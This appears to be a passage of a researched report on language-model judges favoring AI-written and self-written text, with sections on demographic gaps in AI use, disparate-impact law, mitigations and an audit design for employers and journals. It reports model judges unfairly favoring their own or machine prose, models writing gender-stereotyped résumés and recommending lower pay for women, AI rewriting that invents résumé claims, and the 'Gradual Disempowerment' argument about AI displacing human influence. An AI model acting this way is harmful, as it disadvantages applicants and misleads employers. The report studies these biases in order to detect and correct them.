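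This supports the feedback argument. But training on MS MARCO, which predates ChatGPT by years, also made Contriever favor machine text (last row of the table), so keeping machine text out of the training data may not prevent the preference. Dense retrievers are also much simpler than LLM judges, and the experiment covered one round of training.

*CHASE* (2026) simulated writers who revised their texts over 20 rounds to rank higher with an LLM judge. The features that helped a text rank well became less closely related to its independently judged quality, though the pattern varied by subject. The judge model stayed the same throughout, so the simulation could not show whether its preferences would have grown.

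In other simulations, much of the growth under study comes from the setup itself. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) adds one machine-written document per round until such documents make up two-thirds of the pool. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), a model answers questions from documents it wrote itself, with no new writing from anyone else. A full test would let a judge select texts, train the next judge on the selection, add new human writing each round, and check whether the gap between the judges and human readers widens.

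### Disadvantages that outlast the bias

Laurito and colleagues argue that the harm to people could accumulate even if the bias stays the same. They borrow the idea of cumulative disadvantage from research on racial discrimination, where unfair treatment by one institution can worsen a person's chances at the next. People who lose sales to AI-written offers have less money to invest. AI agents that prefer one another's offers might form trading networks that leave people out. Past losses can also become a reason for later ones. A lender may refuse loans to sellers who write without AI because accurate figures show that they earn less, even though a biased shopping assistant caused the low earnings.

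The last of these is the most troubling because correcting the assistant would not restore the sellers' records. But the comparison with race is limited because a seller can start using a chatbot tomorrow, so the disadvantage need not last a lifetime. Laurito and colleagues predict these effects but did not test them in their experiments.

A pro-AI slant in models' advice could also lead employers to adopt more AI judges, but no one has tested that step either.

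*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest version of the argument, which is that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on workers has more reason to educate them and give them a say than one funded by oil. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens even if no AI system tries to seize power.

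Competition would drive the change, since companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't. Employers and workers would also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes that outcome more likely. A remedy in one area can create a problem in another. For example, if governments tax AI profits and distribute the money, people will depend more on the state while it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

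Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will outcompete people by being better or cheaper, so their argument doesn't require biased judges. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, notes that such scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. A preference for AI text would add to the competitive pressure by favoring AI even where people's work is equally good. It would also give writers a reason to cater to models, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to do as AI systems become a larger part of the audience. But a model's preference among product descriptions is very weak evidence about the future of democracy. Better evidence would come from the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major business decisions that AI mostly makes and the share of popular content that people create.

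### Whether employers and vendors would correct it

Differences between models could stop a small advantage from growing. Yang and colleagues found that about as many models marked down their own answers as favored them, which makes it less likely that one company's model will dominate by choosing its own text. This does little to help people who write without AI, though, if the models still share a preference for machine-written prose.

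A preference can also change a lot when a vendor retrains its model. Training on human passages strengthened Contriever's preference for human text, and the bias toward algorithms that Bo and colleagues found in models from 2024 had mostly faded in the betting test by 2026. But a vendor would have to measure a preference before it could deliberately reduce it, and retraining for other purposes could just as easily strengthen it.

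Employers have a motive to correct the bias because it makes them lose good people. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that under perfect competition, biased employers lose out to fairer ones until the bias has no effect. They add that later economic models, which assume less perfect markets, allow the bias to persist.

The size of the bias matters here too. In the shortlist example, an unaided applicant's chance fell from 10% to 8.3% when half of the applicants used AI. If AI adds a fifth of a standard deviation to scores that otherwise measure ability perfectly, the people who get in because of it are almost as good as those they replace. The shortlist's average ability therefore falls by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is too little for any employer to notice.

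If the bonus were a full standard deviation, AI users would be shortlisted at nearly seven times the rate of unaided applicants, and the shortlist's average ability would fall by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Making the bonus five times as large therefore makes the employer's loss almost twenty times as large. As a result, competition is more likely to correct a severe bias than a mild one, even though a mild bias can reduce unaided applicants' chances by a sixth at every employer that has it.

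## Who is disadvantaged, and whether the law sees it

Surveys suggest that social groups differ in how often and how well they use AI, so a language model's preference for AI text may disadvantage some groups more than others.

### Who uses AI

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% said yes.

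| Group | Uses chatbots (Pew) | Household used AI (Census Bureau) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest income group | 41% | 40% |
| Highest income group | 66% | 77% |
| Women | 47% | 52% |
| Men | 50% | 62% |
| Black | 49% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 50% |
| White | 46% | 57% |
| Asian | 70% | 78% |

The gaps by education and age are even wider. In the Census data, 75% of people with a bachelor's degree reported AI use in their household, compared with 30% of those who had not finished high school. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. Household use was also lower among people without a job (44%) than among those with one (67%). This is worrying because people out of work have the most reason to apply for jobs, although some of those without a job may be retired.

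Pew finds that men's lead over women in chatbot use, which was 11 percentage points in 2024, has almost disappeared. But men are more likely to use a chatbot every day (27%, compared with 20% of women) and are more confident using one.

AI use also differs widely between countries. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated that 25% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South.

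All these figures count AI use of any kind, even only asking a chatbot for recipes, so they are a rough guide to who gets help from AI with a cover letter.

### Why access is not enough

The quality of the tool can matter. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, the model judges chose GPT-4's descriptions much more often than GPT-3.5's. When GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT users had to pay for it, while the free version ran on GPT-3.5. The gap between paid and free tools may be smaller now because free models have improved a lot. In the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, the choice among three strong models mattered far less than whether the applicant used one at all.

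Applicants' skill in using a model also matters. In the same résumé experiment, GPT-4o favored its own summaries much more strongly when it had written them from the whole résumé than when it had only polished the applicant's own summary. An applicant who knows to paste in the full résumé and the job description may therefore gain much more than one who only asks the model to polish a summary.

Some of that extra gain may come from invented claims. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026), three open-weight models rewrote real résumés to match job postings in eight occupations. The screening tool scored each résumé on its similarity to the posting and did not use an LLM judge. A single round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. The original résumés did not support 37% to 74%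 of the rewritten sentences.

When Pappalardo corrected or deleted the unsupported content, nearly all of the improvement in match disappeared, but more than a third of the original top five still dropped out of it. Applicants who check what the model wrote could therefore lose out to rivals who don't. Giving everyone the same tool would not restore the original ranking either.

Applicants who write in the model's best language may also have an advantage. The judge in *Fairness or Fluency?* favored English answers over equally predictable Chinese ones. The same bias could affect an international funder that accepts proposals in several languages. People who write in a language with little training text may also get weaker help from the model.

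Women may face a larger penalty than men for using AI openly. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which people judged the same AI-assisted CV under the name Emily or James, and were twice as likely to doubt Emily's competence. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, attribute women's lower use of AI partly to their seeing it as riskier than men do. If the penalty is common, this caution is reasonable, but women who avoid AI give up any advantage that a model judge gives to AI text.

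### Writers working in a second language

Mathew and colleagues found that model graders penalized small errors in longer essays more than human graders did, so AI corrections could help people who write in a second language more than most writers. But an institution that restricts AI may check their work with a detector, and detectors have sometimes misclassified second-language prose as machine text.

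The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time treated predictable text as a sign of AI writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only 12%.

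A later study, *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), trained detectors on GRE essays and found no bias against non-native speakers, so the 61% figure does not fairly describe every detector today. But a detector trained on one exam's essays may do worse on other writing, and even a low error rate matters when students submit many essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays at random, a student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation. If it tends to misclassify a particular writing style, it will wrongly flag the same students repeatedly.

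The detector results also bear on why judges favor AI text. If they favor it because it is predictable, they should give high scores to some of the second-language essays that the detectors misclassified. Comparing judges' scores with expert marks for such essays would help distinguish a preference for predictable prose from a preference for polished style.

### Gender signals in AI-written résumés

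AI help may also add signals about the applicant that a judge then responds to. *Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in *PNAS* in November 2026, tested this with 35,280 AI-written résumés. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the six models that wrote them were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, and one each from DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Meta. The résumés covered 98 occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender in the prompt, then had models score the candidates and recommend a salary.

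The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier identified the intended gender 81% of the time. Deleting names from AI-written résumés may therefore not make an employer's evaluation gender-blind. However, a classifier trained for this purpose may pick up clues that a recruiter or a screening model would ignore.

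In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, the models scored female candidates about 2.7% lower. In a simulated hiring round, these candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, the models scored female candidates higher by about the same amount. The wording of the résumé affected the score, and so did the candidate's stated gender, even when the researchers changed nothing else. A woman applying for a male-dominated job could therefore be disadvantaged when a model writes her résumé and again when a model judges it.

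Averaged over all occupations, the difference in scores was close to zero. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who thinks this could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs. Women's CVs for truck driving scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing scored higher when presented as women's. By contrast, VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which models favored women overall and disadvantaged Black men. The mix of occupations might explain why the models favored women, but it does not obviously explain why they disadvantaged Black men.

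The models also recommended lower pay for women, by 1.6% on average, when they were given the applicant's gender. That is about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and it could lead a woman who asks a chatbot for advice to request too little. When the researchers used names to signal gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

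Telling the models to be neutral hardly helped, and telling them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Giving them more detail about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, although the bias in scoring remained. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the experiments were in English, focused on the American labor market and did not follow real applicants. The study also did not compare AI-written résumés with human-written ones, which may contain similar signals.

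### What disparate impact means

To claim discrimination, an applicant who loses to a worse candidate with a better chatbot has to show harm to a protected group, such as one defined by race, sex or national origin. Authorship is not a protected trait. Neither is income or education, although some of the largest gaps in AI use are between income and education groups.

The relevant legal idea is usually disparate impact, which British and EU law call indirect discrimination. It covers a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but excludes one protected group much more than another without a good enough reason. In the United States, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the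 employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with a smaller disparity.

Pappalardo's results are relevant to the employer's defense that rewarding AI-rewritten résumés helps to find better workers. That is hard to argue if most of the gain from rewriting comes from claims that the original résumé does not support. The defense would be stronger if AI only corrected spelling and made real skills easier to see.

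American agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rough test of whether a disparity is large enough to matter. Under the rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority, but applicants can still sue.

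Whether a disparity appears can depend on which decisions are counted together. Stanford HAI reports that one hiring-software vendor's recommendations showed no adverse impact when researchers pooled all positions, but did when they examined each position separately. The Bocconi study has the same problem, since its average difference between men and women hides differences within occupations.

### A case that passes at each stage and fails overall

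Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B use AI, and the two groups are equally qualified. AI users pass each stage at 1.4 times the rate of unaided applicants. If an unaided applicant's chance is u, then at the first stage

A's pass rate = (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.4) × u = 1.32u

B's pass rate = (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.4) × u = 1.20u.

B passes at 1.20 / 1.32, or 91%, of A's rate, which is well above 80%. To follow the groups through more stages, let R be the overall advantage of AI users so far. Then

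B's rate / A's rate = (0.5 + 0.5R) / (0.2 + 0.8R).

| Stages completed | Overall advantage R | B's rate as a share of A's, this stage alone | B's rate as a share of A's, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.40 | 91% | 91% |
| Two | 1.96 | 92% | 84% |
| Three | 2.74 | 93% | 78% |

The whole process fails the four-fifths test even though each stage passes it. Cubing 91% gives 75%, which is slightly lower than the actual overall ratio because AI users make up a growing share of the people remaining in both groups, making the groups more alike at each stage.

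Federal guidelines start with the whole selection process for a job, so an employer that runs all three stages should find the 78% if it compares hires with applicants. An employer that checks each tool separately would miss it. The law is harder to apply when different institutions run the stages. If a university grades an essay, a foundation awards a scholarship and a company screens a résumé, each can show an acceptable figure, and no one is responsible for the combined result.

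Even a single employer may have too few hires to prove a disparity. If one unaided applicant in ten passes each stage and each group has 10,000 applicants, about 24 people from A and 19 from B would get through all three stages. Chance could easily produce that difference. The first stage has many more people to count, but the gap there is smaller, with B's pass rate at 91% of A's.

The example also needs a large overall advantage, since B's rate falls below 80% of A's only when R exceeds about 2.4. In the more realistic examples of repeated screening, R was about 2, which gives 83%. I therefore treat the 78% as a warning about how to audit a process, not as a prediction that employers are breaking the rule.

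Survey figures also give mixed results. With an R of 2.74, Black applicants would pass at 77% of the rate for Asian applicants based on Census figures for household AI use, or 84% based on Pew's figures. Applicants aged 50 to 64, of whom 42% use chatbots, would pass at 81% of the rate for those under 30.

Such a disparity can also arise when both groups use AI at the same rate but it helps one group less. Suppose 80% of each group uses AI, but it multiplies the chance of passing by only 1.25 for B, perhaps because B's members have less practice with prompts or work in a language the model writes less well. B's first-stage pass rate is again 91% of A's, but a survey of access would show no difference between the groups.

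A claimant would also have to show that a model was responsible. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 15,000 job seekers have joined an age-bias case against the hiring-software maker Workday, and that Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. A claim about AI-written text would face the same question of whether a model scored the applicant.

### When AI help narrows the gap

The calculations so far assume that both groups write equally well without AI. If they don't, AI can help the group that starts behind. The writing tools studied by Wiles and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues both helped weaker writers most.

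*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) found the same in ordinary office writing. In the experiment, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and half of them could use ChatGPT. People who had done poorly on a first task without AI gained the most, which narrowed the gap in quality. The graders were people in the same occupations, so a model's preference for AI text can't explain the result.

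Suppose members of group A who don't use AI have a chance u of passing. Group B writes in a second language, and awkward phrasing lowers its chance without AI to 0.8u. If AI removes this disadvantage, and users in both groups have the same chance of 1.4u, the outcome depends on how many people in each group use it. With 80% of A and 50% of B using AI, B's average chance is 0.5 × 0.8u + 0.5 × 1.4u = 1.1u, compared with 1.32u for A. B's pass rate rises from 80% to 83% of A's, even though B uses AI less. If 80% of B used it, B's rate would be 97% of A's.

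However, the chance for people in B who still write unaided falls from 80% of A's average to 61%, because A's average has risen and their own chance has not. An audit that compared only the two groups overall would show an improvement.

Model judges should also be compared with the people they replace. *Your resume is your gatekeeper* (Pisanelli, 2022), a study of an older kind of automated résumé screening, found that human recruiters' stereotypes gave women a 69% lower chance of an interview than equally qualified men. Automated screening reduced the gap by 43 percentage points. A model judge could reduce one unfair disadvantage while adding another for people who write without AI.

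## Measures that institutions can take

The right remedy depends on which bias an institution has. The simplest to fix are label effects, which an institution can prevent by removing the label. A journal can show authors' statements on AI use to its editors but remove them, along with any names in the filename, from the copy it gives an AI reviewer. This would prevent the penalty that Leysen and colleagues found for papers that credited all the work to AI. Editors could still ask for a closer check of experiments that an AI agent ran.

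Pro-AI bias matters most when someone asks a model for an opinion without giving it any data. Guey and colleagues recommend that organizations test a model before relying on its advice about personnel policy. Supplying relevant records, such as wages or error rates, should also help. In Bo and colleagues' betting test, newer models used such records better than older ones did.

Self-preference and AI-text preference are harder to remove because the judge responds to the text itself, which it has to read.

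### Changing the judge

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies on their résumé summaries. First, they told the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. Second, they had the judge vote with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little preference of their own. The table gives the selection gaps against human summaries, in percentage points, at equal measured quality.

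| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The paper describes these as reductions of 17% to 63%, but its table shows 17% to 62% for the instruction and 60% to 71% for the vote. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o chose its own summary about four times out of five, a gap of 61 points.

The vote's better result may come mostly from added noise. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on 100 pairs of chatbot answers that differed clearly in quality, and it picked the better answer 51% of the time. If both small models chose at random, they would agree half the time and settle the vote, and the large model would decide only when they split. That alone would cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41. If the small models shared a tendency, such as picking the first item, they would agree more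 often and the gap would shrink further.

The same noise would weaken the panel's judgment of merit. If a large model picks the stronger candidate 90% of the time, a majority vote between it and two models that choose at random would do so only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues' results cover only the preference, so an employer should check that such a panel can still tell strong candidates from weak ones.

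The instruction is very easy to add, but it may not work for other tasks. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to grade only the correctness of the content and to disregard writing style. Changes in style still had moderate to very large effects on both models' essay grades, but hardly affected grades for math and programming. Llama 3.3 70B is also the model that responded best to the instruction about résumés.

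Yang and colleagues had the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these won overall. The idea is that a familiar style might sway the verdict on clarity without also deciding the one on accuracy. In the four models they tested, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, and the models were still about as good at spotting clearly better answers.

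Most of that improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, from 31 points to about 9. The average reduction for the other three models works out at only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure of 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first, a common alternative, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. The experiment did not include human text, so it is unclear whether separate verdicts would reduce the preference for AI text.

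### Changing the model's internal activity

Another measure is to change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of its network produces as it reads. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B when it made biased and unbiased choices. They used the average difference between the two sets as a steering vector, which they added to the activations to push the model toward unbiased choices. They also made steering vectors by searching for the numbers that best produce the desired verdict.

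The model compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three outside models voted on which summary was better, so the researchers could sort the model's choices into justified and unjustified ones. The researchers also tried a reminder in the prompt and extra training on examples of good and bad choices.

| Remedy | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
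|---|---|---|---|
| Best-balanced steering vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Extra training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The reminder reversed none of the unjustified votes. Steering reversed nearly all of them, but it also reversed about half of the correct votes. Suppose a judge makes 100 choices, of which 20 are unjustified votes for itself, 40 are justified votes for itself and 40 are correct votes for the rival. Steering would leave about 39 wrong choices instead of 20, while extra training would leave about 18.

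Based on this evidence from one small model, steering is not ready for use in judging applicants or students. Most institutions couldn't use it anyway, because it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to hosted models usually don't provide. Some of the "unjustified" votes may also have come from uncertainty rather than self-preference, as Roytburg and colleagues later found in other experiments.

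### Buying the judge from another vendor

Suppose a judge adds 2 points to any AI-written text and 1 more to text by its own model. If the employer switches to another vendor's judge with the same preference for AI-written text, applicants who used the first model lose the extra point, but everyone who used AI keeps the 2 points. Averaging scores from many vendors' judges doesn't remove those 2 points either because, as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, averaging cancels only the biases that differ between judges.

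Models from different vendors can share a bias toward formatted text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the simple code that produces headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the models, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, so changing vendors can help if the institution tests for the particular bias. But GPT-4o also had the largest gap in favor of its own résumé summaries, so a model without one bias can still have another. Removing the formatting from every application is a more reliable fix for formatting bias.

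Panels also improve accuracy less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely helped, since they tended to be wrong about the same items.

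The membership of a panel can matter more than its size. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on their panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. An institution that uses a panel should therefore choose its members before seeing any results.

### Changing what the judge reads

A judge that sees more facts may rely less on style. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When the judges read only the letter, letters by the most favored model scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates. When the judges also read the CV, the largest lead was 0.12 points.

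This test compared only AI-written letters, so adding the CV might not reduce their advantage over human letters as much. With the CV, DeepSeek V3.2's rankings depended more on which model wrote the letter, instead of less. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most sensitive to the writing model when it was given only letters, and the least sensitive when it was given both documents. An employer should therefore test a judge on the same files it will read in practice.

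A structured form asks for licenses, years of experience and past duties in separate fields, with little room for prose. A model then has less writing style to favor, but the form also leaves out achievements that don't fit the fields, which could hurt people changing careers. Applicants can still exaggerate. Employers have used the pymetrics games, which removed prose altogether, but the recommendations still differed by race for some positions.

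A work sample, such as a short coding task, is closer to the job than a cover letter. But AI can do the task for applicants who complete it at home, and a supervised task takes time that people with jobs or children may not have. Interviews also provide evidence beyond prepared text, but the experiment with AI interviewers tested who should ask the questions, not whether an interview should replace the letter.

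The institution could also rewrite every entry in one style before judging. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found that small edits reduced self-preference, but a fuller rewrite increased it. When the judge first paraphrased the rival's answer into its own style, it chose its own wrong answers more often. Once both answers were in the same style, it seemed to favor the one it agreed with. This may be a problem for grading and peer review, where the judge can disagree with the content, but it should matter less for résumés.

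Institutions that rewrite submissions in a common style also need to choose that style carefully. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), all six AI reviewers gave lower scores to 504 conference papers after a rewrite in a less confident style. If a conference rewrote every paper this way but kept its old cutoff, it would reject more papers. Removing hedges would instead make a careful author's tentative result look as certain as a careless author's.

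Rewriting would also remove evidence of writing ability, which some jobs require and most essay assignments are meant to test. It could add false claims too, as it did in Pappalardo's experiment with résumés. None of these rewriting experiments took place in a real selection process. An institution that wants to try rewriting should let applicants approve the new version before it is judged.

### Adding a human reviewer

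Many institutions rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but people may follow the model instead. Guey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who got recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. People without recommendations chose candidates from each group at equal rates. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) attributes a 90% figure to recruiters. Both appear to refer to a study by Wilson and colleagues, which did not include human-resources professionals, according to *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026). Experienced recruiters might overrule the AI more often.

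Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters generally believed that they had the final say, but many used AI to define the job, write the interview questions or summarize candidates. A recruiter who disagrees with a model's recommendation can still be relying on the model's summary. The recruiters were a small group who already used AI and agreed to talk about it, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

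Overruling the software doesn't always lead to better decisions either. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Mitchell Hoffman describes managers who could ignore a job test's recommendations. Those who often did so tended to hire people who left sooner. The test was not a language model biased toward AI-written text, so these managers had less reason to distrust it than a recruiter might have now.

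*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends experiments that compare people working alone with people who see the AI's prediction, either by itself or with supporting evidence. It suggests measuring how often reviewers correct the AI and how serious the remaining errors are. An employer could start by having recruiters record their own scores before they see the model's.

Recruiters also need to read some of the applications the model rejected. Suppose a model rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants. At five minutes each, a recruiter could read a random 45 of the rejected applications in less than four hours. If three of those applicants deserved an interview, the model probably missed about 60 good applicants in all, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. If most of the good applicants it missed had written their applications without AI, the employer should look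 into the cause.

### An audit for an employer or journal

An audit needs one test of whether the model and people disagree about AI prose, and another of how much this disagreement changes which applicants advance. In the first test, the employer compares two versions of the same application.

1. Collect about 300 past applications that people wrote without AI, and have a model polish each one without adding facts. Use at least two writing models, one of them from a different family than the judge. A person should check that the facts still match.
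2. Have the judge compare the two versions of each application against the real job description, once in each order.
3. Have three experienced recruiters compare each pair too, without knowing which version is which. They should see the same material, answer the same question and follow the same rule for ties.
4. Subtract the share of choices in which recruiters picked the polished version from the share in which the model did.

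If the model chooses the polished version 75% of the time and the recruiters 60%, the excess is 15 points. Suppose the employer wants to rule out an excess of 10 points. With d as that limit and s as the standard deviation of the difference between model and recruiters on a single pair, the number of pairs it needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² = 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.01 = 282.

The 1.96 is for a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives a judge with no excess an 80% chance of passing. The 0.36 assumes a standard deviation of 0.6, which is somewhat cautious. Three recruiters would make about 900 comparisons in total, which would take 30 hours at two minutes each.

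The audit should also report ties and reversed verdicts. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order effects were about as large as the demographic differences it was meant to detect. In Awuni and colleagues' panel of older open models, 55% of verdicts changed when the order was changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, a much better judge, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

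For the second test, the employer replaces a random half of the applications in a past pool with polished versions, and the tool draws up a shortlist as usual. The employer then switches the halves and runs the tool again, so that each person competes once with each version. The advantage ratio r in a realistic pool is the share of polished applications that make the shortlist divided by the share of unaided ones that do.

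A reasonable limit for r is 1.25. At that point, unaided applicants pass at 80% of the rate of AI users, the same proportion as in the four-fifths rule. No law sets this limit for authorship, so it is a judgment call, and an employer that uses several screening stages should choose a lower one. If one applicant in ten makes the shortlist, the number of applicants needed to rule out a ratio of 1.25 is roughly

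n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.9 / (0.1 × (ln 1.25)²) = 2,830.

The real number should be smaller because many people will make both shortlists. A small employer could combine several jobs or ask its vendor to run the test for many customers at once.

The employer should not deploy the tool if the 95% interval for r reaches 1.25, unless the first test shows that recruiters favor the polished versions about as much as the model does. The test shows this if the interval for the excess stays below 10 points. An inconclusive result also counts as a failure, because otherwise a vendor could pass by running an audit too small to find anything.

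The employer should also repeat a run with nothing changed, because some applicants will gain or lose a place even if authorship makes no difference. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, adding cover letters from a single model to every file pushed about two of the top 25 candidates out of the top half. When different models wrote the letters, the differences between them pushed out about two more in the worst combination.

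A journal could run a similar audit on old submissions. It would have a model polish each paper without changing the results, then send the original and the polished version to different human reviewers, since a reviewer who had read one would recognize the other. The AI reviewer could score both. The journal would then check how many papers crossed its acceptance cutoff because of the polish. Employers and journals should repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model.

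### What rules require

AAAI-26 added AI reviews, while ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Editors can learn from this disclosure how an author used AI, but not whether an AI reviewer favors AI prose. Bans on AI writing are hard to enforce, as suggested by the many essays flagged at a master's program that had one.

Legal rules on hiring focus on demographic groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Xu and colleagues argue that existing fairness audits don't directly address a model's preference for its own text. A tool could treat men and women equally and still favor applicants who used a chatbot.

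The EU AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk and requires an assessment of whether they meet its standards. Pagan and colleagues think regulators could use this requirement to make vendors test for bias toward text written by particular models, but they say current guidance does not address this bias. Regulators still have time to add it to the guidance, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems in hiring and education to December 2027.

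Xu and colleagues propose that organizations disclose when they use AI to screen résumés, and that outside auditors measure self-preference as well as demographic bias. Given their results, auditors should also measure preference for AI-written text in general, since a tool could show no preference for its own text over other models' text and still reject most people who write their own résumés. If the audit compared several screening models, it could also help an applicant in an American disparate-impact case show that a fairer tool would have worked as well.
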